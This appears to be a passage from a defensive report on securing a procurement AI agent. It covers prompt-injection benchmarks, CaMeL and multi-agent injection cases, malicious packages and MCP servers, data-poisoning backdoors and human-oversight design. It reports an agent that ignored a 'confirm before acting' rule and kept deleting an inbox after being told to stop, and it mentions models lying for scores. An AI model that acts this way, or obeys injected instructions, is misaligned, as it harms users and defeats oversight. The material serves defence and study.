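Gray Swan's newer tracker gives the latest independent comparison. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi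 K3.1 Pro. The software company could make the procurement agent about 40 times easier to hijack by switching it to a cheaper model, without changing anything the manufacturer would notice.

These results support hardening in one respect, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the earlier competition. But rankings depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in the system card's test without safeguards, with an attack success rate of 0.93%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Gray Swan also supplies much of the public evidence, including the competition, the benchmark and the tracker. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its own findings, but tests by other organisations would still be valuable.

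Tests of this size also can't show that a model is safe enough for a busy mailbox. If an operator expects 10,000 independent injection attempts and wants less than a 1% chance that any succeeds, the success rate per attempt must be about one in a million, which is too low for a test with a few hundred scenarios to confirm.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and they try to prevent harm when that happens. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that make an agent dangerous in combination: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that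 needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private messages from the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties because the assistant has to read the spam, open the inbox and send an email. Removing any one property stops the attack. The table applies the same choices to the procurement agent, which currently has all three.

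| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads email only from trusted senders | Reads only invoice details that staff have typed in |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Works in a test environment with no real data | Sorts incoming email without access to contracts or payments |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Prepares payments that a finance employee must release |

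The manufacturer already uses the last option for payments, but must apply it to every action that matters. If the agent can edit supplier records without approval, the fraudster's email can make it change the supplier's bank account, and the finance employee may later release a payment to that account because it looks normal.

Removing untrustworthy inputs is difficult because a fraudster who breaks into the valve supplier's real mailbox becomes a trusted sender. Closing off communication also takes care, because an agent can leak private data in the web addresses it visits. The travel assistant in Meta's example may therefore open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself.

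An agent can safely change its permissions during a session if it does so in the right order. Meta describes an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. It must not switch back during that session, because a malicious page stays in the model's context after the agent has finished reading it. A new session starts with an empty context, but if the agent reads back notes it saved earlier, an instruction from the page may return with them. Operators should therefore treat saved notes as untrusted.

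The rule is easy to apply because a designer needs only a list of the agent's tools, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed. But its categories are coarse, so a $20 payment and a $2 million payment both count as changing things. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an agent's answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule is especially hard to apply to background work, because many useful agents need all three properties when nobody is available to approve their actions.

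### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to let an agent keep all three properties. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. In the procurement agent, it would work as follows:

1. The purchasing manager asks the agent to prepare payments for the morning's invoices. A *planning model* sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the emails, extract the supplier and amount from each, look up the contract, and draft a payment if the amounts match.
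2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each email as a value that the planning model cannot see.
3. When the program needs to find the amount in an email, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools. It can only return an answer, which the interpreter also stores as untrusted.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against the manufacturer's security policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

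The fraudster's email may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can't edit supplier records. The planning model could have included such an edit in the program, but it never receives the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted text can't add a new action to the plan. The text can still influence which planned branch the program takes. If the email gives a strange amount, for example, the program may send the invoice to a clerk instead of drafting a payment.

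An attacker can also change the values within a valid plan. If the program takes the account number from the email, the fraudster can supply their own and get paid without adding any action to the plan. A policy can prevent this by requiring the payment tool to accept account numbers only from the supplier register. CaMeL's protection therefore depends partly on whether someone at the manufacturer thinks to write that policy. The system also cannot stop the quarantined model from giving a human reader a false summary, such as one saying that the valves have arrived.

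Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates to several others. They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. When every agent used CaMeL, the rate fell to 0.2%. The researchers set no security policies, so these results show the effect of separating the plan from the data.

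Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this doesn't show general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Still, a supporter of hardening could fairly say that CaMeL brought no measurable gain in security for this model and these attacks.

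On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, however, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The main difficulty is that the planning model must write its whole program before anyone has seen the data, so the researchers had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent that finds a contract's prices are in a separate annex can open the annex, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allows for it.

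The remaining successful attacks exploited requests passed between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the records to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent sent the records to both Julie and the outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the messaging agent treated text as an instruction even though it had been untrusted in an earlier agent.

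The researchers proved that if agents can pass results to each other freely and at least one tool returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded against it in the tests. The change lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by only 0.85 for the two strongest models. The procurement agent and its contract-reading sub-agent would need this separation too.

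CaMeL is also difficult to build well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises its use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because some of the language's features make it hard to check in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. It also says a sandbox can't replace CaMeL, because if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information and, according to PYMNTS, is meant to prevent indirect injection deterministically.

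### Choosing a defence for each task

Few companies rely on only one approach. OpenAI trains its models against injection and also tells companies, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds. Meta offers PromptGuard alongside the Rule of Two. The practical disagreement is over what an operator may safely allow an agent to do once its model has performed well in tests.

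For payments, the evidence favours limits built into the system's design. The steps are mostly the same each morning, so a planning model can write them in advance. A single successful attack could cost more than the whole system saves, so even a 0.2% success rate is too high when attackers can try again for free. An operator that can't yet build something like CaMeL can still block edits to supplier records and require payments to go to accounts on file.

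The manufacturer can't fully plan a research task, such as having an agent search the web for alternative valve suppliers, because each page may suggest the next search. A well-hardened model is a better choice here, provided it has no access to contracts or payments. A page containing injected instructions could still make it recommend a worthless supplier, so a buyer should check the supplier independently before anyone signs a contract.

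The balance may change in either direction as models improve. Stronger models resist more attacks unaided, so CaMeL adds less protection, but they also usually lose less performance under its restrictions. That loss might become small enough that operators use such designs by default, as they now encrypt web traffic.

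## Supply chain integrity

CaMeL can keep an email from changing the procurement agent's plan, but an attacker who has altered CaMeL's interpreter, or any other software in the agent, doesn't need to send an email. The software company that built the manufacturer's agent wrote only a small part of its code. The rest comes from a model developer, public software repositories and firms such as the maker of the currency converter, and most of these have suppliers of their own.

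### What an agent is assembled from

| Component | What it is | What an attacker who controls it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model learned | A chance to plant a hidden trigger in every agent built on the model |
| Model weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Direct influence over everything the model writes, including tool calls |
| Framework | The harness and its supporting code | The model's whole context, and the power to make or alter any tool call |
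| Packages | Ready-made code on which the framework and tools rely | Whatever the running program can reach, often including passwords and keys |
| MCP servers | Programs that offer tools and data | All the data the agent sends them, and a way to put instructions into the context |
| Tool descriptions | The text from which the model chooses a tool | More use of the attacker's tool, and another place for instructions |
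| Skills | Downloadable folders of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | Instructions the model is likely to trust, and code on the agent's computer |
| Other agents | Agents that take over part of the work | False results, and requests that seem to come from a colleague |

Poisoned training data could affect every customer of a model's developer, but the attacker can't be sure it will work. A malicious software package reaches fewer people but takes effect immediately. Programmers download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and installing one package may automatically download others. A software company may therefore depend on hundreds of packages that nobody there has heard of.

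A malicious package can also use an uncompromised agent to attack the agent's user. In August 2025, attackers published eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, the malware looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each victim's computer and prompted them to search the machine for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then published what they found under the victim's GitHub account. The versions stayed online for 5 hours and 20 minutes.

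### Look-alike tools and tools that change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of *squatting*, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate or similar name. Fraudsters have long done the same with software packages and web addresses.

The email service Postmark offers an official MCP server on GitHub, postmark-mcp, that lets agents send email. In September 2025, a developer using the name "phanpak" published a package with the same name on npm. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that phanpak copied the official code and added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The emails still reached their recipients, so neither the agent nor its user had any reason to notice. Researchers described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use (The Hacker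 News, 2025).

The added line appeared only in version 1.0.16. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, says that the earlier versions worked perfectly and won users' trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which would have left only two days to build that trust.

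SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email security company, counts 1,643 in total. Koi estimated that the line might have exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that this estimate is based on download counts and that the true number may be lower, since not everyone who downloaded the tool necessarily sent email through it.

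A reviewer could have read version 1.0.15 line by line, found nothing wrong and approved it. If that approval covered every version of "postmark-mcp" rather than only 1.0.15, the next update would have installed the malicious line under the same approval.

The manufacturer's currency converter is harder to hold to one approved version because it runs on the outside firm's computers. The firm can change the program at any time without changing its name, its description or the numbers it returns in a test. The harness can store the approved description and block the tool if the text changes, but it can't inspect the tool's code. The manufacturer's best protection is to send the converter only an amount and two currencies, so that a malicious version receives very little information.

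The persuasive tool descriptions that the agencies warn about can be an attack even when the tool's code is harmless. If the maker of a poor currency converter describes it as the official one, to be used before all others, a malware scanner would not detect the problem. Operators can replace the descriptions of approved tools with their own plain ones, which also removes any instructions hidden in the originals.

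The agencies also warn about tools and agents that load new packages while they run. Suppose the procurement agent can write and run small programs and needs to read a scanned contract. It may find a suitable package and install the newest version within a few seconds, before anyone at the organization has reviewed it. If an attacker published that version ten minutes earlier, probably nobody elsewhere has reviewed it either.

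### The March attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that agents and other applications use to access many companies' models. It often holds the API keys for all of these companies' services, which makes it a valuable target for theft. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run while they build their software. Attackers compromised Trivy first. Running it in LiteLLM's build process then exposed the token that let them publish under LiteLLM's name.

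PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators quarantined it. Dholakia and Jaff, writing for LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*, put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and should have more accurate times. The malware searched for passwords, keys and other credentials. Hudson Rock analysts later examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

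Callum McMahon, who discovered the malware, had LiteLLM on his system only because a plugin in his code editor had installed it. Integrity360 explains that a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until his system crashed. Without that mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. Others had *pinned* a version, meaning they had set their software to use only that one. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, pinned its components. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university's notice to its users, quotes the company as saying that customers running the image were unaffected.

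### Component lists and approved versions

Besides an approved list of tools and versions, the agencies want organisations to obtain outside components from trusted sources, confirm that they are up to date and keep a registry of them. For the procurement agent, the registry might record each tool's maker and exact version, the data it receives and the employee who approved it.

An application's list of packages should include a *hash* for every downloaded file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash. A lock file records the versions and hashes of all the packages an application uses, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI's staff caution that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, records only names and versions, so its output doesn't give this protection.

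A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the same information in machine-readable form and also records which component brought in which. It lets the manufacturer find out within minutes, without a manual search, whether its agent contains a component with a newly reported security problem, though it doesn't make the component safe. ITPro quotes Koi's co-founder as saying that MCP servers like postmark-mcp don't appear in any asset inventory. Deleting that package from npm didn't remove the copies that people had already installed.

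An ordinary SBOM leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats, therefore have fields for AI models and datasets. A useful list for the procurement agent would name the model and its version, the source of the weights, any data used for further training, the MCP servers, the skills and the approved tool descriptions. Some entries will still be vague, because a model developer may describe its training data only as public web text, and an outside firm may not say what runs on its server. A list the software company made at release will also miss anything the agent installs later.

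### What a signature proves

The maker of a file signs its hash with a private key, much as an agent signs its messages. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file's origin (someone able to use the private key signed it) and its integrity (it hasn't changed since). The check doesn't show that the key's owner agreed to sign, that the file came from the expected source code, or that the code behaves safely.

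LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 showed the difference. The company had rebuilt its release system after the March attack. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it signed its Docker images and let only one account, tied to a laptop in the office, publish releases. Early in the week of 21 October, the team relaxed the one-account rule so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes.

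The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's final analysis of how the attacker got in. On 27 May, someone put a file containing a master key into a public source code repository. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked this one. On 10 October, the attacker used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and the other's to approve it.

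LiteLLM (2026) says it "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would have correctly learned that the release came from LiteLLM's release system. The release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and drew about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. It looked for ordinary passwords and for login files belonging to Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor.

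*Build provenance* is a record of the source code, build system and instructions that produced a file, which adds more facts to check. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades these records. Its first build level requires only that the record exists. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing secrets out of reach of the build's own steps, so that a malicious step can't forge the record.

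After March, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". That assurance alone would not have helped in October. But Help Net Security reports that the build records for the October Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm", does not have. A program that accepted only images built from the real repository would have rejected this one.

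With the owner's access, the attacker could probably have put the malicious code into the real repository, and every field in the provenance record would then have looked right. Provenance shows where a file came from, so it protects users best when several people must review the source and no one person can switch off the review.

LiteLLM switched to keyless signing in mid-November. Its build system now receives a short-lived certificate for each release instead of using a permanent private key, so an attacker can no longer steal the key and sign files elsewhere. An attacker who takes over the release system itself, as happened in October, would still get a valid signature.

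### Poisoned training data

A developer can also sign a model's weights, which protects the manufacturer from files altered in transit. But if an attacker influenced the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a flawed model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training data an attacker must control to plant a backdoor that a certain trigger in the input sets off. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

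The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

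The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, the attacker would have had to supply about 600 times as much.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data in this stage from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. That result matters for small developers. If the software company trains its model further on old supplier emails, a fraudster who has sent it enough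 emails may already have examples in the training data.

The small numbers make these results seem more informative about real agents than they are. Gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor that makes an agent perform a harmful action, such as approving any invoice that contains a certain phrase. More complex behaviour may need more poisoned examples. They also didn't check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker must get them past the developer's filters.

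The study shows that size alone won't dilute an attack. Ordinary tests won't reveal one either, since a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The manufacturer can't inspect a commercial model's training data or search its weights for a trigger it doesn't know. But it can make sure that payment limits are enforced by software outside the model, where a backdoor can't reach them.

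### Approved lists and open registries

With their approved list, the agencies assume that people choose an agent's tools in advance. An agent could also search a public registry and connect to whatever suits its task. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol opened a registry of servers in September 2025. NIST hopes for a market of tools that connect easily, which would be hard to build if every operator had to examine every tool by hand.

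There are good arguments for open registries. An approved list goes out of date, and an agent that encounters an unusual file format has to stop until somebody adds the right tool. Large companies can pay people to maintain a list, while small ones will probably approve the best-known suppliers and never review those choices. Lists also offer less protection than they seem to, because almost any list would have included LiteLLM. Openness also helps people find problems. Thirteen users reported the March malware to PyPI, and when attackers compromised a second package, telnyx, reports from trusted volunteers triggered an automatic quarantine.

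But someone has to install a bad package before anyone can report it. The malicious telnyx versions stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, far too many for its staff to examine before publication. An agent is also a poor judge of an unfamiliar tool because it relies on the maker's description.

The argument for approved lists is stronger wherever an agent holds credentials or private data, provided that each entry covers an exact version. An agent looking for new valve suppliers on the web could try unfamiliar tools in a disposable sandbox with no passwords, where a malicious tool could steal little. The procurement agent could also search an open registry, but only to propose a tool for an employee to examine. This delays some tasks by a day or two, which a manufacturer can usually accept when the alternative is running unreviewed code beside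 its payment system.

### What a small organisation can verify

Nobody at the manufacturer will read the source code of several hundred packages, but a few easier checks would have prevented much of the damage in the cases above.

| Check | postmark-mcp, 2025 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the link from the maker's own website | Would have led to the real tool | No help | No help |
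| Compare the package with the public source code | Would have shown the extra line | Would have shown that no matching release existed | Would have shown files missing from the source |
| Wait three days before installing a new version | No help | Would have avoided it | Would have avoided it |
| Use a lock file with hashes | Would have kept an earlier version in place | Same | Same |

The lock file is the best place to start because it takes little effort and works even if nobody detects the attack. It protects the manufacturer only until somebody updates it, so whoever does should check what has changed. Comparing a package with its source takes more skill. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, also treats a mismatch between the two as a warning sign. Checking the project's page would have been enough to spot the March attack. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM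 got hacked with malware* reports that neither malicious version appeared there.

PyPI calls the waiting period a *dependency cooldown*, and two common Python installers can apply it automatically after a one-line settings change. A three-day wait is far longer than either LiteLLM release stayed available. It would have been too short for postmark-mcp, because OSV's public record of malicious packages did not list it until 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

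Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it, and plans to give customers fixes for the most serious flaws privately before publishing them. PyPI recommends pairing the cooldown with a scanner that looks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates, already skip the wait for security fixes.

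Using fewer components also leaves fewer to check. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one that the French company Mistral provides for accessing its models. LiteLLM was unaffected that time because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package. The software company could likewise replace the currency converter with a few lines of code that fetch the central bank's daily rates.

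The manufacturer depends on the software company for most of this, but it can ask for evidence even if it can't judge code. It can reasonably request an SBOM for each release, proof that a lock file with hashes exists, the name of the repository that should appear in provenance records, and notice before the model or any tool changes. A supplier that can't produce an SBOM probably doesn't know what its agent contains.

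The manufacturer should also know which credentials each component can read. Anyone who installed the October release had to assume that the attacker had the credentials it could read, even after removing the package. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. With a current list of these credentials, an employee could replace the affected keys in an afternoon, starting with the one for the payment system.

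## Human oversight

The finance employee who releases the procurement agent's payments is the last safeguard against most of the failures described so far. A fraudster's email, a malicious currency converter and a misread contract can each lead to a bad draft payment. Whether the employee notices the problem depends on how many drafts arrive, what the review screen shows and how well the employee knows the supplier.

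### Forms of oversight

People can oversee an agent at four points. They can *set limits in advance*, for example by letting the agent draft payments only to accounts on file. They can *require approval* before an action. They can *monitor the agent live* and interrupt it as it works. They can also *review and reverse* its actions afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using approval, monitoring and later review throughout an agent's work, within limits that developers and operators set beforehand.

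Monitoring works only if the agent is slow enough to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. An agent can send several emails in that time, so monitoring is better suited to long tasks whose early steps do little harm. Later review is best for actions that someone can undo. A clerk can correct a mislabelled invoice a week later, but money sent to a fraudster has usually gone by then.

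A stop control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletions regardless of how the model interpreted them.

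IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the highest, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent asks before significant steps. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or after failures. At the lowest, people only observe or audit the agent. One agent can work at different levels for different actions.

Adding forms of oversight may protect less than expected. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely if they also watch its output and interrupt it when needed. This hypothesis still needs testing, but it is plausible because people often relax when they think another safeguard will catch a mistake.

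### What guidance and law require

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an agent needs approval. They call for checkpoints where mistakes would have serious consequences and prior approval for high-impact actions. They also want systems to hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it. Otherwise, an agent that has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions could erase the evidence.

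The procurement agent should not decide which payments are routine, because a fraudster could then avoid review by describing an invoice as routine. When its software summarises a long conversation, the agent may also lose an instruction to ask first. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" rules in its prompt. The manufacturer's payment system should therefore release money only with the finance employee's own login, whatever the agent requests.

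An agent can still usefully ask for help when it isn't required to. The agencies want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not always have asked at the right moments. Such requests are safe as long as the agent can add to the operator's list of required approvals but not remove any.

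IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own checkpoints. Including unusual behaviour is useful because nobody can list every mistake in advance. IMDA's example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. A request by the procurement agent to open payroll files would also qualify, even if the manufacturer had never thought to forbid it.

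Singapore's framework and the joint guidance are voluntary, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

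Article 14 doesn't require approval for every action, and it probably won't apply to the procurement agent, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include recruitment, where X0PA, a software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. It also trains them to recognise likely mistakes, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path.

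### Which of the procurement agent's actions need a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table rates the procurement agent's actions on these criteria, with likelihood meaning the chance of an error. The ratings are judgements made on the assumption that the agent reads email from outsiders.

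| Action | Impact of an error | Likelihood of an error | Reversibility | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an invoice with a contract | Low | Low | Full, since it changes nothing | Occasional checks afterwards |
| Put a disputed invoice on hold | Low | Moderate | Easy for a few days | Review within the week |
| Draft a payment to an account on file | Low until release | Moderate | Easy, by deleting the draft | Limits on each amount and the total |
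| Email a supplier | Moderate | Moderate | None after sending | Approval, unless the wording is fixed |
| Release a payment | High | Moderate | Difficult | Finance employee approves each one |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | High, because fraudsters target it | Difficult once a payment follows | An employee does it after phoning the supplier |
| Accept new contract terms | High | Moderate | Difficult | Purchasing manager decides and signs |

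The manufacturer should not give the agent permission to take the last three actions, so that a person has to carry them out. The agent can still prepare the paperwork, but a persuasive email can't get it to complete the actions.

An action's impact rating can depend on the agent's other permissions. Reading a contract, for example, is low-impact only if the agent can't pass the contents to an outsider. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. Holding an invoice for two days is harmless, but after two months the supplier may stop deliveries.

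Classifying actions in this way can greatly reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals a day if its operator required them only for irreversible actions. The procurement agent's share would probably be higher because much of its work involves payments and letters, but most of its calls would still only read or compare documents.

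### Approving each action or approving a plan

Requiring a person to approve every action creates a record of who agreed to what, but it also risks approval fatigue, which Fisher compares to fatigue with login prompts. An attacker who has stolen a password may send repeated prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. People can develop the same reflex when an agent keeps asking for permission, even with no attacker involved. The record of approvals then loses much of its value, because it can show that the finance employee approved a transfer but not that the employee considered it.

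An agent's requests may be even harder to judge than an attacker's login prompts. An unexpected login prompt is suspicious because the user wasn't trying to log in, whereas a harmful request from an agent arrives among dozens of genuine ones, from a program the user chose to start.

Fisher points to pre-approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy. A person approves a set of actions once, and the agent works within it. According to @IT, the approach also involves stopping an agent that goes beyond the permitted actions. Terminal 3's monthly payroll credential works similarly. Fisher says such plans can reduce fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts, but he offers no measurements.

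For the procurement agent, the purchasing manager might approve this plan at 8:30:

- Read today's invoices from 12 named suppliers and compare them with their contracts.
- Draft payments of up to $5,000 each and $40,000 in total, only to accounts on file.
- Stop at noon, or earlier if an invoice doesn't fit the plan.

As with payment limits, software outside the model has to enforce each line. The finance employee would still release the money, but the manager would now receive a request only when something fell outside the plan, such as an invoice from a thirteenth supplier, instead of each time the agent opened a contract.

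*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated tasks go wrong, suggests that screens showing an agent's work could group actions by goal instead of listing every action in order. They could also prompt people to oversee changes to what they have delegated. This should help people notice when an agent gradually drifts from its task.

Yan tested rules set in advance with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant tried to take 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things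 and reading private data.

The people who set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those helped by the automated reviewer. The difference between the rule-setting and automated-reviewer groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group ran automatically under "allow" rules, so giving too much permission in advance was not the main reason for the group's result.

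The experiment favored step-by-step approval, since 18 requests in a few minutes are too few to cause the fatigue that Fisher describes. No real money was at stake, and Yan added people to the advance-rules group after the initial random assignment. A rule about all spending is much vaguer than a plan that names suppliers and amounts. Still, the results suggest that people put off hard decisions when they can. A flight plan that requires the agent to ask the user at every difficult point saves little effort and may not improve the eventual answers.

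A strong objection to flight plans is that some actions are too grave for advance permission. The manager who approves a plan at 8:30 can't know that someone will break into the valve supplier's mailbox at 10:00. The spending limit keeps the possible loss from a $4,000 payment tolerable, but no limit does that for deleting the only copy of the company's accounts, so a person should check the facts immediately before the deletion.

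The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners requires "prior human approval" for high-impact actions but doesn't say how recent or specific that approval must be. A company might claim that approval of a monthly plan is enough. But the agencies also want approval checkpoints for individual actions, such as deleting critical records, which suggests that each action needs a new decision.

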